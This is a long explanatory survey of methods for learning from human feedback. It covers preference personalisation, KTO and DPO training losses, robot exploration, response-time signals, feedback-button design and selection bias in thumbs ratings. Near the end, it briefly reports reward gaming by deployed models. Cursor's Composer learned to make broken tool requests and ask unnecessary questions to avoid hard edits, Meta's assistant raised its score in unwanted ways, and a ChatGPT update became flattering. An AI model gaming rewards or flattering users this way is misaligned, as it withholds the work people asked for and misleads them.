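*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that asks people fewer questions by learning which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often also want worked examples, so an answer about one helps predict the other. The method matched 80.8% of users' known preferences, compared with 68.5% for a reinforcement-learning method, and needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions. These figures measure agreement with preferences, so they aren't comparable with the win rates above. If someone has an unusual combination of tastes, the system is likely to wrongly predict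 the preferences it doesn't ask about.

### Doubts from real people's recorded answers

A few answers leave a person's weights uncertain. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that earlier methods still produce a single estimate, as if someone with five answers were as well understood as someone with hundreds. Their method keeps a range of plausible tastes for each person, which narrows as answers arrive. It predicted choices better than earlier methods on three existing datasets, both for users it had trained on and for new users.

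Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then tested both on two datasets of real people's answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than a general reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, well within chance.

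They also tried to fit personal weights for 60 new users, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons from each. The personal weights never did better than the shared ones, and after five comparisons they were about 1.2 points worse because they fitted noise. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, their method found them and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found strong personal differences of that kind, but it could have missed weaker or more complicated ones.

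The same paper casts doubt on the published accuracy of LoRe, another factorisation method from 2025. LoRe's software stored preferred replies as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model's.

These findings don't rule out the gains that Shenfeld and colleagues measured. Their pairs contrasted traits such as length and formality, and software chose the most informative pairs for each person. Eldagla and colleagues used existing comparisons that nobody had selected to reveal a person's preferences. A few comparisons may well be enough when the options differ in ways people are known to disagree about. For general conversation, it is safer to start with a shared model and add personal weights only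 if tests show that they help.

Eldagla and colleagues held back some of each person's answers and predicted them twice, first with that person's weights and then with those of another user chosen at random. People's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate in data with planted preferences, but the difference was about zero in the two real datasets.

### When no hypothesis fits

All these methods can find only preferences that their hypotheses can express. Suppose the person using the writing assistant wants replies that a ten-year-old could follow. In each of three comparisons they pick the sample that is easier to read, which happens to be the short one, then the casual one, then the one with examples. The assistant then assigns a 73% probability to the hypothesis that they want short, casual replies with examples.

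That confidence is uninformative in this case, because any three answers to those questions match exactly one of the eight hypotheses, so one of them always reaches 73%. Shenfeld and colleagues may have met this problem with their volunteers. Some preferred the personalised reply almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent, perhaps because the few traits in the model didn't include anything those others cared about.

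To check the leading hypothesis, the designer has to test its predictions on answers the system hasn't learned from. If the hypothesis is right and people err 10% of the time, it should predict about nine of ten further answers correctly. In that case, treating seven or fewer correct predictions as a warning gives a false alarm 7% of the time. This threshold detects 95% of cases where the predictions are right half the time, but only 62% of those where they are right 70% of the time by coincidence. Ten extra questions are a lot for one person, so a product might ask each user one or two and pool the results. The pooled results show whether the hypotheses fit users in general but can't identify the individuals they don't fit.

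Repeating the questions the system got wrong helps separate slips from missing hypotheses. Someone who pressed the wrong button will usually change their answer, while someone with a wish the system can't represent will tend to repeat it.

The designer can also add a ninth hypothesis, "none of these", under which every answer is a coin toss. If the leading hypothesis then correctly predicts only five of ten answers, the odds of "none of these" against the leading hypothesis rise by a factor of about 165. UserAlign's software can give a similar signal when no hypothesis agrees with every answer. It then continues with the best-fitting estimate, but a designer could instead return to the default and ask the person what is missing.

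## Turning judgements into changed behaviour

Software can turn people's answers into changed behaviour in several ways. It can fit a reward model to the answers and train the policy against that model, as in the backflip experiment. It can also train the policy directly on good and bad verdicts, or use the answers only to decide what the system tries next.

### Training against a reward model

This route uses the RLHF loop of practice, comparisons and retraining. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) follow a common schedule for simulated robots, with 50 comparisons after every 5,000 steps of practice. Each time the reward model changes, the software rescores the robot's stored movements so that the robot doesn't learn from outdated scores. Two walking tasks with slower schedules used 500 and 1,000 comparisons in total. A script with access to the true reward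 gave the answers in these tests, so people might need to make more comparisons.

A language model also needs something to stop it from drifting too far from its original behaviour, since a policy that only chases the reward model's score may stop writing grammatical text. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the usual rule in *KTO*. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the original's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its original one, averaged over the trained model's replies. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, and is unrelated to the β that described how reliable people are. The best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, if one reply scores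 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 7.4.

A reward model can score outputs that nobody has judged, so training can continue as the policy's behaviour changes. However, the designer has to train two models. The process is also often unstable, and it is slow because the policy has to keep generating new outputs.

### Training directly on verdicts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the reply a person preferred relative to the one they rejected. But it needs two replies to the same request, and a product that shows one reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating doesn't collect such pairs.

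Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for unpaired verdicts. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each reply, KTO calculates

r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original)

value = λD × σ(β(r − z0)) after a thumb up

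value = λU × σ(β(z0 − r)) after a thumb down

loss = λ − value

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and λ in the last line is whichever of λD and λU applies.

- r shows how much likelier the reply has become since training began. If each of a reply's 200 tokens is now 5% likelier, r is 200 × log(1.05), or 9.8.
- z0 is the reference point, the average amount by which the trained model favours its own replies over the original's. If training makes replies likelier indiscriminately, z0 rises along with r and the loss hardly improves.
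- β sets how quickly the value levels off. The default is 0.1.
- λD and λU set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") replies count.

Suppose z0 is 2 and β is 0.1. After a thumbs-up, the 200-token reply has a value of σ(0.78), or 0.68, and a loss of 0.32. After a thumbs-down, the loss is 0.68. Training lowers the loss by making the reply more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

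Calculating z0 exactly would require many new replies, so the software estimates it from the current batch. It matches each request with the reply to a different request, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Each batch therefore needs at least two examples, and the researchers recommend 8 to 128.

The two λ weights correct for an imbalance between good and bad replies in the feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping (λD × number of good replies) / (λU × number of bad replies) between 1 and 1.5. With 900 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, a designer would set λD to 1 and λU between 6 and 9. λU can go higher if avoiding bad replies matters most, such as when preventing toxic language.

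The researchers made their verdicts from existing comparisons by labelling each preferred reply good and each rejected one bad. KTO matched or beat DPO on this data in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly with GPT-4 as the judge. To check that KTO wasn't benefiting from having both replies of each pair in the data, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only one reply per request, which removed 72% of the data. Its replies beat the reference replies 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs. Each figure is uncertain by almost 4 points either way, so KTO did about as well as DPO with far less data, but not clearly better. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies.

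These results are encouraging for products that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but none of them came from users giving such ratings. A reply rejected in a comparison may still have been good, and a real user's standard may drift in ways that comparisons do not show.

### What KTO does with mistakes and disagreement

KTO's loss flattens at both ends. If r is 50 above or below z0, the reply affects training about 38 times less than it would at z0. This limits the harm from some wrong clicks. For example, a mistaken thumbs up has almost no effect if the model has already made the reply very unlikely. The same is true of a correct thumbs up that contradicts what the model has learned so far, so KTO can fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary. In that case, the researchers suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They expect DPO to work better on comparisons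 with little noise and few contradictions.

A later, related method called binary classifier optimisation (BCO) responds more strongly than KTO to verdicts that strongly contradict the model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) gives its loss as −log σ(r − δ) for a thumb up and −log σ(δ − r) for a thumb down, where δ is again a reference point. When either σ term is σ(−5), for example, BCO applies 99% of its maximum correction and KTO only 3%. Surprising verdicts should therefore help BCO more when they are right and harm it more when they are wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's, its score on school-level maths problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. But they tested this on one model and one dataset, and BCO uses a different reference point.

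The two methods also handle disagreement between people differently, and KTO is poor at preserving it. Suppose 60% of users like a reply and 40% dislike it. With both weights at 1, KTO's average loss is 0.6 − 0.2 × σ(β(r − z0)). This keeps falling as the reply becomes likelier, so training keeps pushing towards the majority's choice, although the push weakens. BCO stops pushing when σ(r − δ) equals 0.6, the share of users who like the reply.

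Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's tendency to follow the majority as an advantage over DPO, which can end up favouring the minority's reply. With β = 0.1 and a 60/40 split, DPO does this only if the original model was at least 58 times as likely to write the minority's reply as the majority's. Their proof for KTO shows that each update moves the model towards the majority's reply, but not that this reply ends up more likely than the minority's.

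Other researchers have extended KTO to different kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, adapts it to models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word.

### Using judgements only to direct exploration

Both approaches so far make people's answers part of what the policy is trained to achieve. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). The robot has a goal, such as a kitchen with three doors open, and people only influence where it explores to find a way to reach that goal.

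1. The software stores every situation the robot has reached.
2. A person sees two of these situations and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. Training fits a model called the goal selector, which estimates each situation's distance from the goal. It uses the Bradley-Terry rule.
4. The software picks a stored situation, usually one that seems close to the goal. The robot returns to it and then moves at random to discover new situations.
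5. The policy learns from everything the robot did. If a series of movements ended with the microwave open, it becomes an example of how to open the microwave, whatever the robot was trying to do.

The last step uses no human answers. A person can wrongly say that a dead end is close to the goal, but the robot's record of how it reached the dead end is still correct.

Suppose the robot can explore from a useful corridor or a dead end, and wrong answers have made the dead end seem 2 units closer to the goal. The software picks each place with a probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance). If α is 1, the robot still explores from the corridor 12% of the time, so progress is about eight times slower than if it always started there. A policy that used the same estimates as its reward could get stuck in the dead end permanently. HuGE loses this protection if α is too large. At α =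 5, the robot would explore from the corridor only once in about 22,000 attempts.

The researchers tested HuGE with 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who supplied 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen task. Each person was asked for about 30 labels, which took less than two minutes. The robot learned the task faster than with simulated labels, and also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people. That suggests a varied crowd doesn't impair the robot's learning, but the crowd also gave 60% more labels than the four people did. The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and may have been more careful than strangers.

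Two real robot arms learned with much less feedback. One learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 labels, and the other to draw the letter U from 150. Each had one annotator and started from five imperfect demonstrations. MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* gives the impression that the 109 people trained these arms, but the paper reports their labels only for the simulated kitchen.

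In simulation, adding errors to the answers slowed learning but didn't prevent success. HuGE also beat a method that used comparisons as a reward. On a block-stacking task, that method failed, but so did the same kind of reinforcement learning when the researchers gave it the formula that had produced the simulated answers. Tolerance of mistakes therefore can't explain all of HuGE's advantage, and some of it must come from learning from every attempt.

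HuGE suits tasks with a goal that the robot can reach and the software can represent. It can't teach a robot to carry a tray politely if the goal specifies only where the tray ends up. Exploring a dead end also takes time on a physical robot, and could be dangerous in a kitchen with people in it.

### Which of five claims earned the thumb down?

A verdict covers the whole output, even when only part of it was good or bad. Suppose a travel assistant makes five claims about a museum: its opening time, ticket price, closing day, nearest tram stop and bag policy. If the user gives the reply a thumbs down because one claim is false, that rating also covers the four true ones.

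The user would have pressed the same button whichever of the five claims was false, so each still has a 20% chance of being the false one. Identifying it would take another 2.3 bits of information (log2(5)), but KTO trains on the reply without them. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so KTO's correction lowers the probability of all five claims, including the four true ones.

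If the assistant answers the same question several times, the replies will contain different claims. Further verdicts can then narrow the search.

| Claims in the new reply | Verdict | Claims still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Opening time, price, closing day | Down | Opening time, price, closing day |
| Opening time, tram stop | Up | Price, closing day |
| Price, tram stop, bags | Down | Price |

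Three more verdicts are enough to find the cause if every verdict is correct. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the same three leave only an 80% chance that the price is the cause. If two claims always appear together, no number of verdicts can show which one is responsible. And if the user disliked the assistant's tone, the search will wrongly identify a claim as the cause.

Comparing near-identical replies gives a cleaner signal. The assistant shows the original reply beside a copy that differs only in the ticket price, and the user picks one. The copy should replace the price instead of deleting it, since the user might otherwise pick the copy for being shorter. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two replies' log ratios, so the terms for the text before the edit cancel out, and those for the text after it cancel approximately, because that text follows different words in each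 reply. Testing one claim at a time takes up to four comparisons.

A follow-up question is usually quickest. If the system asks "Which part was wrong?" and the person taps a sentence, that one answer can provide all 2.3 bits. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) suggests that this adds little work when people have already read carefully. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long replies, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark passages. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each reply, and the software turned each one into an extra training pair. Each comparison therefore produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one, for 9% more time.

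These annotators were judging difficult material, so they spent most of their time reading. On a short reply, a follow-up question could easily double the effort. Users can also identify only the errors they know about. Someone who found the museum shut can say that the reply got the closing day wrong, but someone who just distrusts the reply will guess. The question should therefore include "not sure" and "something else" as answers, and the software should use only the plain verdict when someone chooses either one.

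### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, and software can measure the delay without asking anything more.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Let u be how much more the person values one option, and a the amount of evidence they need before deciding. Then

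average choice / average decision time = u / a

A choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The decision time leaves out the fixed time it takes to see and understand the question. With a = 1, the model gives these averages:

| Strength of preference, u | Better option chosen | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |

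Someone with a preference strength of 2 will probably choose the same option ten times out of ten, and so will someone with a strength of 3, but the second person takes about two-thirds as long to decide. For weak preferences, where choices vary, decision time adds little information.

Using response times reduced errors in simulations based on three datasets of real choices. However, the researchers fitted their model to each participant and then simulated answers from it, so the simulated people behaved as the method assumes. They warn that real response times could be unreliable if crowdworkers get distracted. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea to neural reward models and reports similar gains on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

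The evidence from real text judgements is less favourable. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared response times only within each person's choices, because some people are always slower than others. They trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of two options when the choice was quicker. In simulations, this method needed only 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match ordinary training. It performed poorly on a dataset from 227 crowdworkers. These workers also had to explain and categorise their choices, which probably obscured any link between speed and strength of preference.

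Agreement between people worked better. Each comparison in the dataset had answers from four people, and treating unanimous choices as stronger raised the score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. It also matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four people's answers per comparison, so this method doesn't get extra information from a single click.

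Decision time is misleading when something other than preference causes the delay. If two replies each take a minute to read, half a second of decision time is too small to detect among differences in reading speed, and a very quick click may mean that the person didn't read them at all. Designers who use timing should start the clock when both outputs have finished playing, compare each person's times only with their own, and check that people repeat their quick answers more consistently than their slow ones.

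Mouse movements raise similar problems. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a small text model predicted people's choices with 55.5% accuracy, and adding implicit signals raised this to 59.0%. With only 695 comparisons, much of that difference could be chance. People who agree to press a button also may not expect software to record their mouse movements.

### Pretraining and borrowed labels

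People need to give fewer answers if the reward model starts with some information about the task. Torne and colleagues get this information from demonstrations, in which later moments are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. One demonstration with 100 steps gives about 5,000 comparisons without anyone labelling them. These comparisons overlap heavily, and some are wrong if the demonstrator took a detour, but their method, HuGE, can tolerate this because it uses the comparisons only to guide exploration.

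For a reward model that the policy tries to maximise, pretraining can backfire. Cao and colleagues pretrained one on demonstrations and then fine-tuned it with comparisons, but the robot's success at pressing a button stalled at 20%. They blame the abrupt change from one training objective to another. Their solution keeps the initial reward fixed and learns a separate correction:

final reward = initial reward + learned correction

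With the same demonstrations, success rose to 100%. The initial reward can also be a simple formula, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the button, or code written by a language model. Cao and colleagues report that the method works even when the initial reward's meaning is reversed. But the correction can only range from −1 to 1, so it can't reverse the order of two movements if the initial reward separates them by more than 2.

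Software can also label examples that nobody has judged. It trains a reward model on the human answers, uses the model to predict answers for other pairs, and adds the most confident predictions to the training data. This technique is called pseudo-labelling, and it is used in SURF, one of the methods Cao and colleagues build on.

Suppose a model trained on 200 human answers labels 1,000 new examples with 95% confidence. If that confidence is justified, about 50 of the new labels are wrong. If the model is right only 80% of the time, about 200 are wrong, as many as there are human answers. The errors also tend to be biased in the same direction. A model that has learned to treat length as quality will label long replies as better and then be trained on its own errors. A designer can catch this by keeping some human answers out of training and using them to test the model before and after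 adding the new labels.

### Choosing a route

The number of judgements and how noisy they are limit the choice of method. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of replies after three days and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 20% of their judgements were wrong. Slight preferences were the least consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on clear preferences.

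But errors aren't always independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers were skewed in one direction. In the two datasets they analysed, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Neither KTO's flattened loss nor extra answers can correct a shared bias. Removing inconsistent annotators also carries a risk because it changes whose views count.

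No study here compares all the routes on one task, so the numbers below are rough starting points.

| Judgements available | Rater noise | Who should notice the change | Route to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50 from one person | Any | That person | Choose among presets or fit a few personal weights |
| Several hundred verdicts from one person | Low to moderate | That person | KTO or BCO on an adapter that only this person uses |
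| Hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Low | Everyone | Reward model if behaviour will keep changing; otherwise DPO |
| Thousands of verdicts | Moderate and mostly random | Everyone | KTO, with weights that balance thumbs up and down |
| A hundred to a few thousand comparisons of progress | High | Everyone who shares the goal | HuGE |

Whether a change should affect one user or all depends on what the judgement was about. If the museum's ticket price is wrong, the correction should reach everyone, because storing it in one person's profile would leave the error in place for the rest. But if the user just wanted a shorter reply, changing the shared model would impose that preference on people who like detail. A thumbs down could mean either, so the follow-up question should distinguish "this is wrong" from "this isn't how I like it".

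Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that pooling judgements of taste with a method that favours the majority could also make people's preferences more alike over time, because the models people use influence what they come to like. They also see an opportunity, because cheap verdicts make it easier to hear from under-represented groups and to serve different models to different users.

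## Collecting judgements from people who use the product

A product's users can supply far more judgements than paid raters, and they are judging work they need. But they choose when to answer, and most never do. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting product feedback and reports that often only a fraction of 1% of feedback prompts get a response. Those who respond tend to be upset or delighted rather than merely satisfied.

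### From the button to the training data

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends the wrong size of shoe. Several things have to happen before a thumbs down can change the model:

1. **The screen shows a button.** On a phone, the user may first have to hold a finger on the reply.
2. **The user notices the button and presses it.** Most people who got the wrong size will just search again.
3. **Software stores the press.** It needs to keep the request, the reply, and the versions of the model and the feedback screen. It should also count the replies that nobody rated, since the team can't calculate a click rate without that number.
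4. **A filter removes bad data.** According to Au, when researchers ask people to explain a negative rating, some turn out to have misread the scale, clicked by accident or been angry about a different product.
5. **Training uses whatever is left.**

Filtering complaints can also do harm. Au describes teams that check complaints against other measurements of the product to find the "legitimate" ones. A team that keeps only the complaints its measurements confirm will learn mostly about problems it could already detect.

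### Why people miss or misread the button

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback tools in a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They then asked 24 eBay staff to assess the feedback tools in 12 products and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

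Many feedback tools were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or pressed and held it, and others were in a menu where people expected to find settings. Thumb icons placed on top of an image sometimes blended into it.

People who found the thumbs didn't always know what they were rating. When a screen showed both generated text and recommended listings, some thought the thumbs covered only the listings, while others thought they covered everything or the feature as a whole. If the software treats every thumbs down as a rating of the text, it will sometimes penalise good text because the listings were bad.

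Some testers saw the thumbs as a simple vote and looked elsewhere to report serious harm or a technical fault. A low number of thumbs down for harmful replies is therefore weak evidence that such replies are rare. Testers also had trouble with the category labels: they mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and doubted that they could tell whether something broke copyright or privacy law.

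The prototype showed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the output. Pressing one opened a form with an optional text box and, after a thumbs down, eight optional categories. A thank-you message then included a link to withdraw the feedback within about six seconds. Most testers liked having ready-made categories, but most didn't realise they could choose more than one. Many overlooked the withdrawal link. They generally preferred thumbs to a five-star scale or a text link.

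Every tester noticed the thumbs when they were below the output. However, the researchers had asked the testers to imagine a problem and report it, so they were already looking for a way to give feedback. The study doesn't show how many shoppers would notice the thumbs in ordinary use, or whether the new design would raise response rates. There were also few testers, all aged between 36 and 70.

The recommendations are still sensible and easy to try. Frik and colleagues suggest putting high-contrast thumb buttons directly below the output and, if the screen shows several things, adding a bold label that names what the user is rating. They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" option for people who think a thumb rating isn't serious enough.

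### What 44% approval can mean

Even a visible, well-labelled button collects skewed feedback if some people are more likely to press it than others. This is selection bias, the error that occurs when the people who give feedback, or the moments when they give it, aren't typical.

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies, and users are satisfied with 80% of them. Satisfied users press thumbs up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs down 5% of the time. The 8,000 good replies then get 80 thumbs up, and the 2,000 bad ones get 100 thumbs down. The dashboard shows 44% approval (80 of 180 ratings), even though users were satisfied with 80% of the replies.

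If the team knows the two click rates, it can work backwards. Dividing 80 by 1% gives 8,000 good replies, and dividing 100 by 5% gives 2,000 bad ones. In fact, it only needs R, the number of times more likely dissatisfied users are to click:

share of good replies = R × thumbs up / (R × thumbs up + thumbs down)

With R = 5, this is 400/500, or 80%. Because there are only 180 clicks, the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 84% even if R is exactly right.

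But the clicks don't reveal R. All of these products would produce the same dashboard:

| Good replies | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 80 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 80 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 80 | 100 |

A team might measure the click rates once and keep using them, which works until the rates change. Suppose an update makes the assistant worse, so only 70% of replies are good. At the same time, a redesign makes the thumbs-down form longer, and half of the users who would have sent it give up.

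| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 80% | 70% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 5% | 2.5% |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 70 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 75 |
| Approval on the dashboard | 44% | 48% |
| Estimate with the old R of 5 | 80% | 82% |

Quality has fallen by ten points, yet both the dashboard and the corrected estimate have gone up.

The one warning sign is that the old click rates give the wrong total. At those rates, 70 thumbs up imply 7,000 good replies and 75 thumbs down imply 1,500 bad ones, or 8,500 in all, but the assistant wrote 10,000. With so few clicks, this 15% gap could be chance, but across 100,000 replies it would be clear evidence that the click rates had changed.

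The safest remedy is to pick replies at random and have someone judge each one, whether or not anyone clicked. A sample of 400 gives the share of good replies to within about four percentage points, and the team can then recalculate both click rates. The team should repeat this after every change to the feedback screen. If users do the judging, the team also has to follow up with those who don't answer, or the sample will have the same bias as the button clicks.

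Selection bias affects training as well as measurement. In the original example, 56% of the verdicts are negative although only 20% of the replies are bad. KTO's weights can balance the totals, but they can't provide feedback on kinds of reply that nobody rated. If people rarely rate recipes, the model will learn little about them whatever the weights are.

### A statistical correction and its assumptions

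Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a method for estimating quality without judging a random sample. It works in three steps:

1. Software groups conversations by topic, based on the text of the requests.
2. A statistical model estimates the click rates and the share of good replies in each topic. Topics with few clicks borrow information from the others.
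3. The method averages the topics according to how often they occur, instead of how many clicks they get.

The third step corrects for topics that attract unusually many clicks. It can't correct for dissatisfied users clicking more within a topic, because each topic has three unknowns (quality and two click rates) and only two useful counts. The method therefore needs rough starting assumptions about the click rates. By default, it assumes that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with a wide margin around both figures.

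The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of model replies with scores from GPT-4. They treated high-scoring replies as good and simulated the clicks. In their main test, 62% of replies were good, but the estimate from raw clicks was 26%. Weighting the topics correctly raised the estimate to only 36%. With the assumptions about click rates, the estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

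In 50 repeats of the simulation, the interval always contained the true figure, but it was typically 40 points wide, too wide to tell whether an update had helped. The correction can also make the figure less accurate. When satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, the corrected figure was off by 12.5 points, compared with only 2.5 for the raw figure.

The method relies on strong assumptions. Within a topic, the chance of a click must depend only on whether the reply was good. Clicks must also be honest, so coordinated voting would defeat the method. The starting assumptions must be roughly right too. In this test they were, partly by design, since the simulated satisfied users clicked 7% of the time on average.

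For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the click rates from the dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of the replies are good. In the shopping example, this gives an R of 100/80, or 1.25, when the true value is 5. The formula above then returns 50%, as it would for any counts, because the rates were calculated by assuming 50%. The wide margins allow the model's estimate to move away from 50%, but the clicks provide little evidence for moving it all the way to 80%.

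The method also discarded the 49% of conversations that didn't fit clearly into a topic, so its estimate doesn't cover them. The method may be useful for finding topics that need attention, but for estimating overall quality, a random sample of 400 replies is simpler and much more precise.

### Training on accepted suggestions

Some products treat ordinary use as feedback, which gives them data from the majority of users who don't volunteer any. Cursor is a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, though it doesn't show a suggestion for every one.

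In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So showing a suggestion raises the model's average score only if the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. At 40%, the average score is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the threshold to 50% by scoring acceptance at 0.5 and rejection at −0.5. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

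This kind of training needs data on whether users accept suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their choices and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, programmers who had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions would now accept about 303 of 790, so they'd have to ignore 487 unwanted suggestions instead of 700. Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code was any better.

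Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of approval, because programmers may accept a suggestion that is only partly useful and then delete the rest. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many characters of each suggestion stay in the code.

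A rejection is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of loop, in which the software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who spends 15 seconds reading a suggestion carefully is recorded as rejecting it. The model also gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. If it wrongly learns that people dislike suggestions in a certain type of file, it may stop making them and get no feedback to correct the mistake. Showing a few doubtful suggestions at random reduces this risk.

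In 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. The company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

As a side effect, the training also taught Composer to avoid negative rewards by making broken requests to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Scoring silence at zero is useful in Cursor Tab because the programmer can carry on typing. But when someone has asked for a finished piece of work, a reward that makes it safer to do nothing encourages the model to avoid hard tasks.

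### Training on "love" reactions

Meta has trained a chat assistant on feedback that users give deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Meta researchers, describes a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to receive a "love" reaction. The researchers trained the assistant to raise that prediction along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%.

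That shows that a rare, one-sided signal can change a deployed model, but not that most users were happier. If one reply in 1,000 had received a love reaction before, a 28% rise would mean 1.28 in 1,000, and we would still not know what users thought of the rest. The researchers also found that the assistant could raise its score in ways they didn't want, so they had to balance the prediction carefully against the other two scores. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when thumbs ratings helped make a ChatGPT update excessively flattering.

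### Reading reactions in conversation

People who never press a feedback button may still write "no, I meant the blue one" or ask the same question again. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such reactions give a model information it couldn't infer without them.

The researchers first took 500 good replies and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. In one example, a database command that should have deleted only inactive accounts would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve each reply, once with a simulated user's comment and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

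| | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The comments helped, especially the smaller model. But another, stronger model, asked to choose the better of the two revisions, often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with the comment resolved a real complaint, the judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time if the larger model had written it and 54% if the smaller one had. For planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%.

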